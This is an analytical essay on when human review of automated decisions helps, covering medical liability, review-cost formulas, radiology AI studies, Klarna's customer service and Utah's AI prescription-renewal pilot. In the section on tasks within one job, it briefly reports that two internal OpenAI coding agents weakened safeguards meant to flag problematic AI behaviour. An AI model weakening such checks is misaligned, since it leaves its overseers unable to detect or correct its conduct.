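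The first stage is the stronger part of the proposal. A hospital could follow it by running its software silently, then measuring how often its own radiologists override planted errors and how often they change correct answers to wrong ones. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a similar choice for regulators enforcing the AI Act, between simple checklists and costly experiments on whether oversight works. Regulators would need an experiment to learn whether anyone presses a stop button in time, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

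Green proposed the second stage for government, and it suits police and welfare agencies better than private firms. It could fail in the same way as individual review, since a committee can approve a report without understanding it. The evidence on how well people oversee algorithms is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green cites one study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and accepts that better design and training might help. The evidence supports making an agency prove that its reviewers are useful, but it doesn't justify assuming that they never are.

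### What a weak duty still provides

A defender of these laws can fairly reply that even poor review has some value, because it gives the affected person somebody to contact and leaves a record of who decided what. OQ could challenge her score because the law gave her a right to ask for information and a regulator to complain to. At Cigna, the doctors' signatures apparently did little for patients at the time, but journalists later used the records of who signed, and how quickly, to expose the practice.

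The reply is a good argument for contact points and records, but a weaker one for compulsory signatures. Software can log each decision, the data behind it and the model version more reliably than a hurried doctor can. A law could require those logs and a named office that must answer complaints by a deadline, without anyone pretending to have examined each case. The office would need the power to reverse decisions.

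A false signature can also make things worse for customers, who may be less likely to appeal if they believe a doctor has studied their file than if they know a computer refused them. The signature also identifies a person who can be blamed for the decision.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in the 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organizations behind it.

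One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane. The pilots received much of the blame. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly, with unreliable readings, and do a kind of flying that automation had given them little chance to practice, a problem Bainbridge had described in 1983.

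Green gives a more recent example from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use or sell the system.

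The officers had some control, since they could have investigated further before arresting anyone. Elish's idea doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine, but it is a reason to compare the blame a person receives with the control they had, including whether they had the time and information to act differently.

### Clinician, hospital or developer

Suppose a hospital buys software that marks chest X-rays as normal, and the hospital asks its radiologists to confirm 60 of these results an hour. The software misses a tumour, a radiologist signs the report, and the patient's cancer spreads. The radiologist's name is on the report, but the hospital set the pace and the developer built the software.

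In most of the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused the harm. Following the software's advice is not a defense in itself. But overruling it may also be risky, since research mentioned earlier suggests that doctors who do so are more likely to lose in court. The law professors Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that the rules encouraged doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. Such rules protect patients from reckless use of a new tool, but they also discourage doctors from following it when it is right and ordinary practice is wrong.

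A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, though often not for that of independent contractors, and many American doctors are contractors. It can also be negligent itself, for example by buying software it never tested or by giving staff too little time. It makes sense to hold the hospital liable for these choices because no individual radiologist can change them. A hospital also sees thousands of cases, so it can notice patterns that individual doctors would miss. But a small hospital may not have the staff to test complicated software and would have to depend on the developer's figures.

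Developers can correct a fault everywhere at once. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same software, and a known fault makes each of them miss one tumour every five years. Together they miss 20 tumours a year. If each leads to $300,000 in compensation, the total is $6 million a year. A developer who had to pay it would gladly spend $1 million on a repair. A single hospital would pay an average of $60,000 a year and couldn't repair the model anyway. If the hospital's ten radiologists paid instead, they would pay an average of $6,000 each and could only respond by looking longer at every film.

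It is often hard to make developers pay damages. American courts disagree on when software counts as a product under the law on defective goods. A developer can also argue that it sold only an aid and that the doctor was supposed to check the result, so a human in the loop can shield the developer from legal as well as moral blame. The contract may also require the hospital to cover the developer's losses.

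The EU is making such claims easier. Its new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and is due to apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the patient shows that it is likely. But an error isn't always a defect, so if software misses 2% of tumours, as its developer openly stated, and careful radiologists miss 4%, a patient whose tumour the software misses may have no claim against anybody. A hospital or a public fund could compensate such patients without finding fault, using money the software saves.

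Whoever had control should be liable, as far as a court can establish who that was. If the developer knew that the software missed tumours behind the heart and didn't warn its customers, the developer should bear most of the cost. If the developer gave a clear warning and the hospital still allowed only a minute per film, more of the responsibility belongs to the hospital. The radiologist is most clearly at fault if they had enough time, the warning and an earlier scan showing a lump, but signed without looking. When no clinician signs, as Utah's waiver for AI prescribing allows in some cases, the hospital or developer should accept liability in advance, so that an injured patient doesn't find each of them blaming the other.

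## Which decisions can be handed over?

Where the law doesn't insist on a person, an organization can compare the cost of human review with the harm it prevents. The accuracy formula treated every error as equally serious and the reviewer's time as free. With costs included, review pays when

*e·h·L − (1 − e)·f·M > r*

Here *L* is the cost of a system error that takes effect, *M* is the cost of a wrongful override, and *r* is the cost of one review. The other letters mean the same as before.

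Suppose software marks 10,000 chest X-rays as normal and a radiologist checks them at $15 each. The radiologist overrides half of the software's errors (*h*) and 2% of its correct answers (*f*). A missed illness costs $10,000 on average, and a wrongful override leads to a $200 scan.

- If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, the radiologist catches 50 missed illnesses, worth $500,000, and orders 198 needless scans for about $40,000. Review is worth about $46 a film, three times its price.
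- If the software is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the radiologist catches five missed illnesses, worth $50,000, and still orders about $40,000 of needless scans. Review is worth about $1 a film, so the hospital loses $14 on each one.

The break-even point is an error rate of about 0.38%, or one film in 260. In the first case, the radiologist corrects 50 wrong results but makes 198 correct ones wrong. This lowers overall accuracy, but the review is still worthwhile because a missed illness is fifty times as bad as a needless scan.

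The calculation applies to one kind of output at a time. When the software marks a film as abnormal, the costs are reversed, because accepting a false alarm costs $200 and dismissing a real illness costs $10,000. A radiologist who wrongly dismissed 2% of real findings would cause an average of $200 of harm per sick patient. The hospital might therefore let one radiologist add a finding but require two to remove one.

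*L* should include harm to everyone, or an organization will review the wrong cases. An insurer that counts only its own financial losses will check payments carefully but rarely check refusals, since a wrong refusal costs it nothing unless the customer appeals.

Rare errors can also account for most of the average loss. If 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million, *L* is about $10,000. A reviewer who catches half of the cheap errors but never the expensive one saves about $50 per error, while the formula gives about $5,000. The organization therefore needs to know *h* for the errors that do the most harm.

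### What the formula leaves out

Review may keep radiologists in practice. Suppose the hospital stops checking the 10,000 films with a 0.1% error rate, saving about $140,000. Its radiologists still read 1,000 difficult films, of which the software gets 100 wrong. If their catch rate *h* for these errors falls from 50% to 45% for lack of practice, five more errors get through, costing $50,000. The hospital still saves money overall, but a fall to 36% would cancel the saving.

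Reviewers may also notice that a system has started to fail. If the software's error rate jumps from 0.1% to 1%, checking 10,000 films a month gains the hospital about $310,000 a month instead of losing it $140,000. Checking every film to guard against such a failure therefore pays only if the error rate is that high nearly a third of the time. A random audit of 200 films a month is much cheaper, costing $20,000 even at $100 a film. It would typically find about two errors in a month when the software is failing and usually none in a normal month.

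The value of what an organization learns from its reviewers is harder to estimate, but a bank would probably learn more by making test loans to randomly chosen applicants than by having loan officers review every application.

Responsibility can be reason enough to keep a decision with a person, even when a calculation of costs and benefits favors automation. California's rule on medical denials applies even if the software is more accurate than the physician, and an insurer elsewhere might still have people handle refusals so that customers can be heard.

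These omissions aren't automatically a reason to keep the reviewer. A radiologist who signs off on a scan every few seconds gets little practice and is unlikely to notice a failing system. It is often better to pay for practice, audits and an appeals office directly, and to subtract their cost from the savings from handover.

### Features of a task that matter

Few organizations know all the numbers in the formula. Six features of a task give a rough idea of them.

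| Feature | Safer to hand over | Riskier to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Paying a claim slightly too little | Removing an organ |
| Severity | Filing an invoice | Setting a chemotherapy dose |
| Speed of feedback | Forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand | Screening for cancer |
| Ease of checking | Finding a signature on a form | Judging whether a job applicant will do well |
| Stability of the cases | Reading one standard form | Pricing houses during a boom |
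| Errors in many cases at once | A slip that affects one customer | A pricing model that overvalues every house |

Reversibility and severity determine *L*, but an organization can reverse a mistake only if it finds out in time. If a hospital discovers a wrong "normal" report the next day, it can correct it with little harm to the patient. If it finds out two years later, a missed cancer may have spread. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals (described in the section on staged withdrawal) starts with decisions that a clinician has already made once. This should make bad renewals rarer, but not easier to notice.

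Whether ease of checking favors handover depends on whether the decision can be reversed. When answers are easy to check, reviewing them takes little effort and is accurate, both before and after a decision. The organization can therefore let the system act on reversible decisions and check them later, but irreversible ones are well worth checking beforehand. The hardest tasks are those where mistakes are permanent and nobody can check the answer, because human approval adds little protection. The organization should use the system for these tasks only if it has good evidence that patients or customers do better with it.

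Errors that affect many cases at once can ruin an organization even when their average cost is modest. One insurer might lose $1 million every year to scattered mistakes, while another has a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million to a single fault in its model. The expected loss is the same, but the second insurer could go bankrupt. A hundred adjusters are less likely than a single model to make the same mistake on many claims at once. But a shared error is easier to correct once found, because the insurer can search for every affected claim.

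### Handing over some cases and deferring others

An organization doesn't have to hand over a whole task, because it can have the system defer the doubtful cases. In principle the confidence threshold belongs where the chance of an error reaches the break-even point. The costs here are those of the earlier example, with an invented spread of 10,000 films:

| Software's confidence | Films | Errors | Error rate | Value of review per film |
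|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% | $1 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 30 | 1% | $46 |
| Low | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | $496 |

Sending a radiologist only the 4,000 films the model is less certain about, and releasing the rest, leaves the hospital about $84,000 better off than checking every film. This misses three errors that a radiologist would have caught, but it saves $90,000 in reading time and avoids about 120 needless scans. If the hospital looked only at the overall error rate of 1.36%, it would conclude that it should check every film.

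Deferral may also help reviewers pay attention, if Dell'Acqua is right that people check more when errors are more common. A radiologist would encounter one error in about 74 films in the full set, but one in 31 among the deferred films.

All this assumes that the software is more accurate when it is more confident. It made the six errors in the top row with high confidence, so a slightly higher threshold may not remove any of them. If they share a feature, such as a tumour behind the heart or a patient under 16, the hospital can defer every film of that kind, whatever the software's confidence. If they have nothing in common, the hospital can find them only by auditing the released films.

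### The Danish X-ray studies

Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues tested this kind of sorting in two studies of past X-rays from Danish hospitals, published in *Radiology* in 2023 and 2024. In the first, a commercial tool examined 1,529 X-rays, of which radiologists judged 429 to be normal. RSNA reported that the tool cleared 120 of those, or 28%. That was 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. Among outpatients, who are more often healthy, the tool cleared 11.6% of all X-rays.

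The tool also recognized 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal films, so it must have missed about ten. Since it marked roughly 130 films normal, nearly 8% of those were abnormal. For a hospital deciding whether to release the "normal" reports, the right value of *e* is this 8%, rather than the under 1% of abnormal films that the tool missed. Most of the misses mattered little, and only one, the faint pneumonia, was critical, so the average *L* was probably low. However, one critical miss among 130 films is too little evidence to base a policy on.

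The second study compared several thresholds on 1,231 abnormal films and 730 unremarkable ones. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* puts the share the tool cleared at 24.5% to 52.7%, depending on the threshold. The counts below are calculated from these percentages.

| Abnormal films the tool caught | Normal films cleared | Abnormal films cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|
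| 99.9% | about 179 | about 1 |
| 98.0% | about 385 | about 25 |

Moving from the strict setting to the loose one releases about 230 more films, and roughly one in ten of them is abnormal. A hospital should judge the loose setting by those extra films, because the abnormal rate across all released films makes it look safer than it is.

Even so, the tool missed critical findings less often than the original radiology reports did, but its mistakes were more serious on average. For example, one critical mistake out of four is fewer than two out of ten, but it is a larger share. Plesner attributed the difference in severity to radiologists' knowledge of why the patient had come in, and concluded that software issuing reports by itself has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. In the formula, *L* is higher for the software's errors, so matching the human error rate isn't enough.

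A stricter threshold would have prevented some of the misses. At the loose setting, but not the stricter ones, the tool cleared the film of a 67-year-old woman whose tumour resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. It missed a 49-year-old woman's broken rib at every setting. The radiologist missed it too, so requiring a human signature probably would not have helped.

In both studies radiologists labelled old films, and nobody acted on the tool's reports. Plesner wanted the method tested in live use before hospitals adopted it widely.

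### What the radiologists disagree about

Saurabh Jha and Warren Gefter, both of the University of Pennsylvania, debated autonomous chest X-ray reading in December 2025. Jha argued for it and Gefter argued against it. In an informal poll for RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter.

Jha and Gefter disagreed less than the poll suggests. Jha wanted the software to answer three questions about a bedside film: where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs are better or worse aerated, and whether there is a collapsed lung. Jha considers the film one piece of data among many, which implies that *L* is low because the treating doctor will weigh the film against other evidence. Gefter opposed "totally autonomous" reading but, as Carey reported, accepted that AI does well at narrow jobs such as recognizing normal films, or screening for tuberculosis where radiologists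 are scarce. Gefter also proposed deferral, in which software reads the findings it can classify with certainty and radiologists read the rest.

Full written reports are harder to hand over. Eun Kyoung Hong compared four generative models and found that, depending on the model, 28% to 67% of reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations. A hospital therefore can't apply one product's figures to another. Hong also pointed out that correcting a draft can take as much work as writing the report, which makes *r* high. These models are now at least a year old, and Hong expected the hallucinations to be solved soon.

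Hong's condition of zero hallucinations is stricter than the formula would require, since radiologists also make mistakes and some invented phrases do little harm. Gefter's objection that nobody can reliably detect drift in real time seems stronger, because it applies even to software that performs perfectly in tests.

### One radiologist or two

The best trial of handing over part of a medical decision comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software estimated each woman's risk and used that estimate to assign her mammogram to one radiologist or two. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

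In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main result for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
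| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the interval cancer rate under the AI arrangement was at most 20% higher than under the comparison arrangement. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI arrangement narrowly passed. The trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers, and at the upper limit of the interval it would lead to about three more per 10,000 women. The rise in the share of cancers found was statistically significant. In earlier results from the trial, radiologists had about 44% fewer readings to do.

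This is strong evidence for removing the second radiologist from low-risk mammograms. It doesn't show that a hospital can remove the first, because at least one radiologist read every image. Since the software also marked suspicious areas, the trial can't separate the benefit of the marks from the effect of the sorting. Feedback was also so slow that the software was several years old by the time the interval cancer rates were published. The researchers enrolled the last women in December 2022 and published the rates in January 2026.

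### Different tasks in the same job

A system can be ready for one part of a person's job and not for another. In *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete different kinds of research tasks that its staff give them. Without human help, the agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

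Across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. A manager who knew only that average would trust the agents too little with monitoring and too much with the code. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the rise may not be entirely due to better agents, since researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

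An agent can be worth using on a task it usually fails, so the success rate doesn't determine which task to hand over either. Suppose an engineer's time to write a piece of code costs $300, an agent can attempt it for $20, and running the tests and reading the result costs $30. At a 25% success rate, the engineer has to write the code three times out of four, so the average cost is $275, slightly less than without the agent. That saving depends on the check reliably catching bad code. An agent that overlooks a fault in a training run may leave nothing to check while the run goes on using expensive computing time, so the task with the 79% success rate may need a backup more than the one with 25%.

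Some tasks are poor candidates for handing over, however often the system succeeds at them, because a mistake in them disables the safeguards for everything else. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. In an earlier post from September, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems".

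### Klarna's partial return to people

The Swedish payments company Klarna quickly handed over customer service to an AI assistant, then took some of it back. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of Klarna's chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna also laid off staff and paused hiring. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't deal with complicated questions. In mid-2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said Klarna would use people for VIP service and AI for easy questions.

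The assistant's share of the work kept growing despite this change, which commentators often describe as a retreat from AI. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million (GPA, *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*, 2025).

Klarna also reported that customer satisfaction had not dropped and was "on-par" with that for human agents. This is compatible with the complaints. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and satisfaction was originally 80% for all questions. If quick answers raise it to 85% for the easy ones and bad answers lower it to 60% for the rest, the average is still 80%. The comparison with human agents is also hard to interpret if they get the harder questions. Klarna could resolve this by publishing satisfaction by type of question, or by sending a random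 sample of easy questions to human agents.

Customer service has an advantage over X-ray reading because customers can often tell when an answer is useless. A button that brings in a person lets the customer trigger the deferral even when the software's confidence is high, but the button has to work. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio had to relaunch its service-desk chatbot because "the opt-out portion failed", its chief information officer said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*.

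### A bank's protocol for deciding

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, try to turn what ordinary cost calculations omit into a procedure. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, though the protocol isn't the bank's official policy. A role has to pass five gates in order:

1. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15%. Otherwise the role stays human.
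2. The risk of losing knowledge that nobody has written down must be below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, or the role stays human.
3. The loss of resilience, such as the ability to carry on when software fails, must be below 0.70, or the role stays human.
4. The risk from present and future regulation must be below 0.70, or the AI acts under human supervision.
5. The damage to trust and morale must be below 0.70, or the AI assists and a person decides.

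A role that passes all five also needs a weighted average risk below 0.60, so several moderate risks together can still trigger supervision. The paper gives four invented examples that would look equally worth automating on cost alone. Invoice entry passes easily, with an average of 0.10. Triage of technical incidents stays with people because its resilience score is 0.82, as does senior architecture review because it scores 0.80 for unwritten knowledge. Coaching of managers fails only the last gate, at 0.83, so AI may assist.

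The protocol requires managers to record whether a manual fallback exists, how long it takes to train a replacement, and whether one employee holds all the knowledge. Those questions would have helped the accounting firm that dropped its fixed-asset software. But none of the protocol's 40 fields records how often the system and the person are each wrong, or whether the person improves the system's decisions, so managers who follow it could keep a reviewer who makes decisions worse.

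The scoring also lets strengths offset weaknesses that should rule out handover. Recovery and handling new threats each make up 35% of the resilience score, and dependence among automated systems makes up 30%. A role with no risk from new threats would score 0.65 and pass even with the worst possible marks for recovery and dependence. A working fallback should be a condition of handover, whatever the other scores are.

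Another check covers whole processes and gives a warning when automated steps account for at least 80% of the working time, unless the law requires a human at some step. In the paper's example, a loan process reaches exactly 80% but gets no warning because the law requires a human in underwriting. This exception is unwise because a legal requirement for a person doesn't ensure that the person could take the work back, as Cigna's batch signatures show.

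Rodríguez Arias et al. acknowledge that colleagues at the lab chose the weights by consensus, that they have no validation results yet, and that they haven't measured whether two analysts would score a role alike. They also assume regulatory risk rises by 0.05 a year, although Britain has just loosened its rule on automated decisions. The protocol is useful as a list of questions, but its scores are not yet a sound basis for decisions.

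### What hospital leaders rule out

Hospitals often decide more informally, by naming uses they won't allow. *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other health systems still exclude some uses of AI. In a survey covered by *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, 62.5% of health system leaders named misinterpretation of data as the top risk of AI without human oversight, and 75% said they relied on people to validate its output. Every percentage in the article is a multiple of 12.5, as it would be if eight people had responded, so the figures may not be representative of hospitals in general.

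The leaders' worry is reasonable, but human validation addresses it only if the validators catch the misreadings, and the heart-sound study shows they may not.

Exclusions also go out of date. Deepti Pandita, the chief AI officer of UCI Health in California, says in Qventus' *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), a software vendor's report, that the health system's governance still has a human in the loop today but may not tomorrow. A hospital can prepare for that by recording a specific reason for each exclusion, such as "We have tested this software on only 40 children" rather than "AI should not make diagnoses", so that a later committee knows what evidence would change the decision.

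## How can human review be withdrawn in stages?

Once a hospital has recorded what evidence would change its mind about a system, it has to collect that evidence. It can do so while people are still checking the system's work, and withdraw these reviewers in stages as results come in.

| Stage | Who decides | What the hospital can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | People, as before | How often the system and people disagree on real cases |
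| Approval of every case | People who see the system's output | How reviewers use the output |
| Retrospective review of every case | The system | What happens once decisions take effect |
| Sampled review | The system | Whether common errors are increasing |

Nobody acts on the software's output in a silent trial, such as the one Storey and colleagues ran on software that picks out normal chest X-rays. If the radiologists don't see the output, automation bias can't inflate their agreement with it. Suppose the software marks 1,500 films as normal and the radiologists report something abnormal on 45 of them. Experts then need to review only those 45 and a random sample of the films that both the software and the radiologists called normal, since both can miss the same faint pneumonia.

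A silent trial can't show how people will behave once they see the software's output. The hospital learns this when radiologists see the output and approve every case. Under full retrospective review, reports go out immediately and a radiologist checks each one soon afterwards, so mistakes reach patients but can be corrected quickly. Sampled review is the only stage that saves most of the reading time, but it leaves most individual errors uncaught.

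Before it starts, the hospital should decide which results would move the system forward a stage and which would move it back. It also has to keep enough reviewers, or another fallback, to make moving back possible.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has published unusually detailed documents about one staged handover. Since January 2026, Doctronic's software has been assessing patients' requests to renew prescriptions, a decision Utah normally leaves to licensed clinicians. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend rules for companies testing AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

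A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. It refers a case to a physician when the case falls outside the guidelines or the information conflicts, for example when the pharmacy records show a newer dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

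The original list had 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion did not cover every drug for which laboratory tests matter. The list included metformin, a diabetes drug, and the memorandum notes that kidney tests matter for it.

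The agreement sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The plan has no silent trial, although Doctronic could have run its software silently on renewal requests that clinics were already handling. The company pointed instead to a study co-authored by its founders, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from judging whether a long-standing prescription is still right.

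The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but it sets no thresholds for these measures. It has no rule for returning to the previous phase, although the state can end the pilot at any time.

### What 250 cases can prove

If the software makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* reviewed cases contain none is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

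*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Cases reviewed, no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Even if phase one went perfectly, the software might make about 12 serious errors among the next 1,000 patients. Whether that is too many depends partly on how often physicians make serious errors when renewing prescriptions, which the pilot can't measure because it has no comparison group.

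A single serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. An organization that finds one would need about 395 cases in all, instead of 250, to show that the rate is below 1.2%.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 40%, 250 reviews provide about as much evidence as 100 perfect ones, and the bound rises from 1.2% to 3%. The rule also assumes that later cases will resemble the early ones. The memorandum acknowledges that the patients who choose to use the service may be unusual in unknown ways.

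### Why pooled results can hide a dangerous drug class

Accounts of the pilot differ on whether the first 250 reviews cover all the drugs together or each class separately. The signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients in total, as *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, also reported. The state later changed the rule so that each medication group must reach 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must also approve the move, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

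The change was a clear improvement. Only five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, about seven of the first 250 patients would be taking one of these five. Even if the software made serious errors with 10% of these patients, there would be a nearly even chance that all seven cases went well. The total would then look like 250 successes, although seven cases without a serious error can't rule out an error rate of 35% for these drugs.

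Under the new rule, and with the same mix of requests, the anti-clotting drugs would reach 250 renewals of their own only after about 9,600 renewals across the whole list. Physicians would therefore keep approving them long after the common drugs had moved to the next stage. But 250 is still a low threshold for drugs that can cause fatal bleeding, and it is probably more than enough for hay fever tablets.

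In its May memorandum, the office proposed extra safeguards for three of the anti-clotting drugs. The software would ask about signs of bleeding before every refill, and anyone who answered yes would be referred to a physician. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days, then twice a year. These safeguards can reduce harm immediately, whereas a larger trial would take years.

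### What the physicians' agreement shows

Reports of the pilot's results quote agreement rates of both 91% and 97%. Both figures come from a data sheet the state released in May, covering the first five months, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains. The percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

- The software recommended 720 renewals. The first physician agreed with about 655 of them (91%).
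- The first physician wanted more information on the other 65. A second physician thought about 43 of these renewals were appropriate anyway, which brings the total to 698 (97%).
- The software deferred 280 requests to a physician. Physicians thought it was right to defer about 193 of them and overcautious about the other 87.

The 91% is the better measure of agreement. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the software, so the second review could only raise the figure. Second physicians would probably have questioned some of the 655 undisputed renewals if they had reviewed them too.

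The difference could decide whether a system advances. Some of Utah's newer pilots require at least 95% agreement, and Doctronic would meet that threshold by one measure but not the other. A state that sets such a threshold should define agreement before it sees the results.

Physicians agreed with the software's recommendations about as often as they agreed with each other, according to the slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. This is a fair test of whether the software behaves like a doctor, but it doesn't show that the recommendations are correct, since doctors can agree and still be wrong.

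The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had gathered. Pharmacy records list the drugs a patient has received, but not test results or diagnoses. If a patient doesn't mention a new kidney disease, the software may renew a drug that has become dangerous, and the physician may agree. Automation bias could make physicians agree even more often. The American College of Physicians argued similarly, in a joint letter to the chair of the state's medical licensing board, that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

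To address the missing records, the office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their health records or have a free video appointment, but let them decline both. It reasoned that a strict requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who might benefit most. A stronger test of safety would be to follow patients for several months and compare their hospital admissions and drug reactions with those of similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

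About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate. An outside team that attacked the software found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

### The licensing board's demand

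On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

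This answered the fear of immediate harm well, but the board's main objection applies to the later phases, when no physician will reassess the patient first. The May memorandum answers that objection better. It points out that doctors covering for colleagues often approve queues of refill requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's permission. It also concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

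The board had a strong case for being consulted earlier. Clinicians had checked the drug list before the launch, but it still included flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. The state removed flecainide after members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. It also removed butalbital, a headache drug, and set up a working group with the medical board. At a June meeting, one member complained that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this", according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

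### Who is liable for a bad renewal?

Patients keep their right to sue Doctronic, and companies in the program must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. But in May the office found that Doctronic's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. The office should have settled this before the first patient used the service.

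Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name. The state's FAQ presents this physician as accountable and says the licensing standards for such professionals are "untouched". But under the signed agreement, the state won't discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, provided they don't deal with the patient. This is fair to a physician who never saw the case, and it avoids a moral crumple zone, but it makes the name on the prescription less of a safeguard.

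Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not yet decided whether the company has the same responsibility a doctor would.

### How far the pilot has got

When Doctronic's pilot began, Medical Economics (2026) described it as letting AI approve some prescription renewals without a physician's approval. Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians were still approving every renewal seven months into the partnership. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

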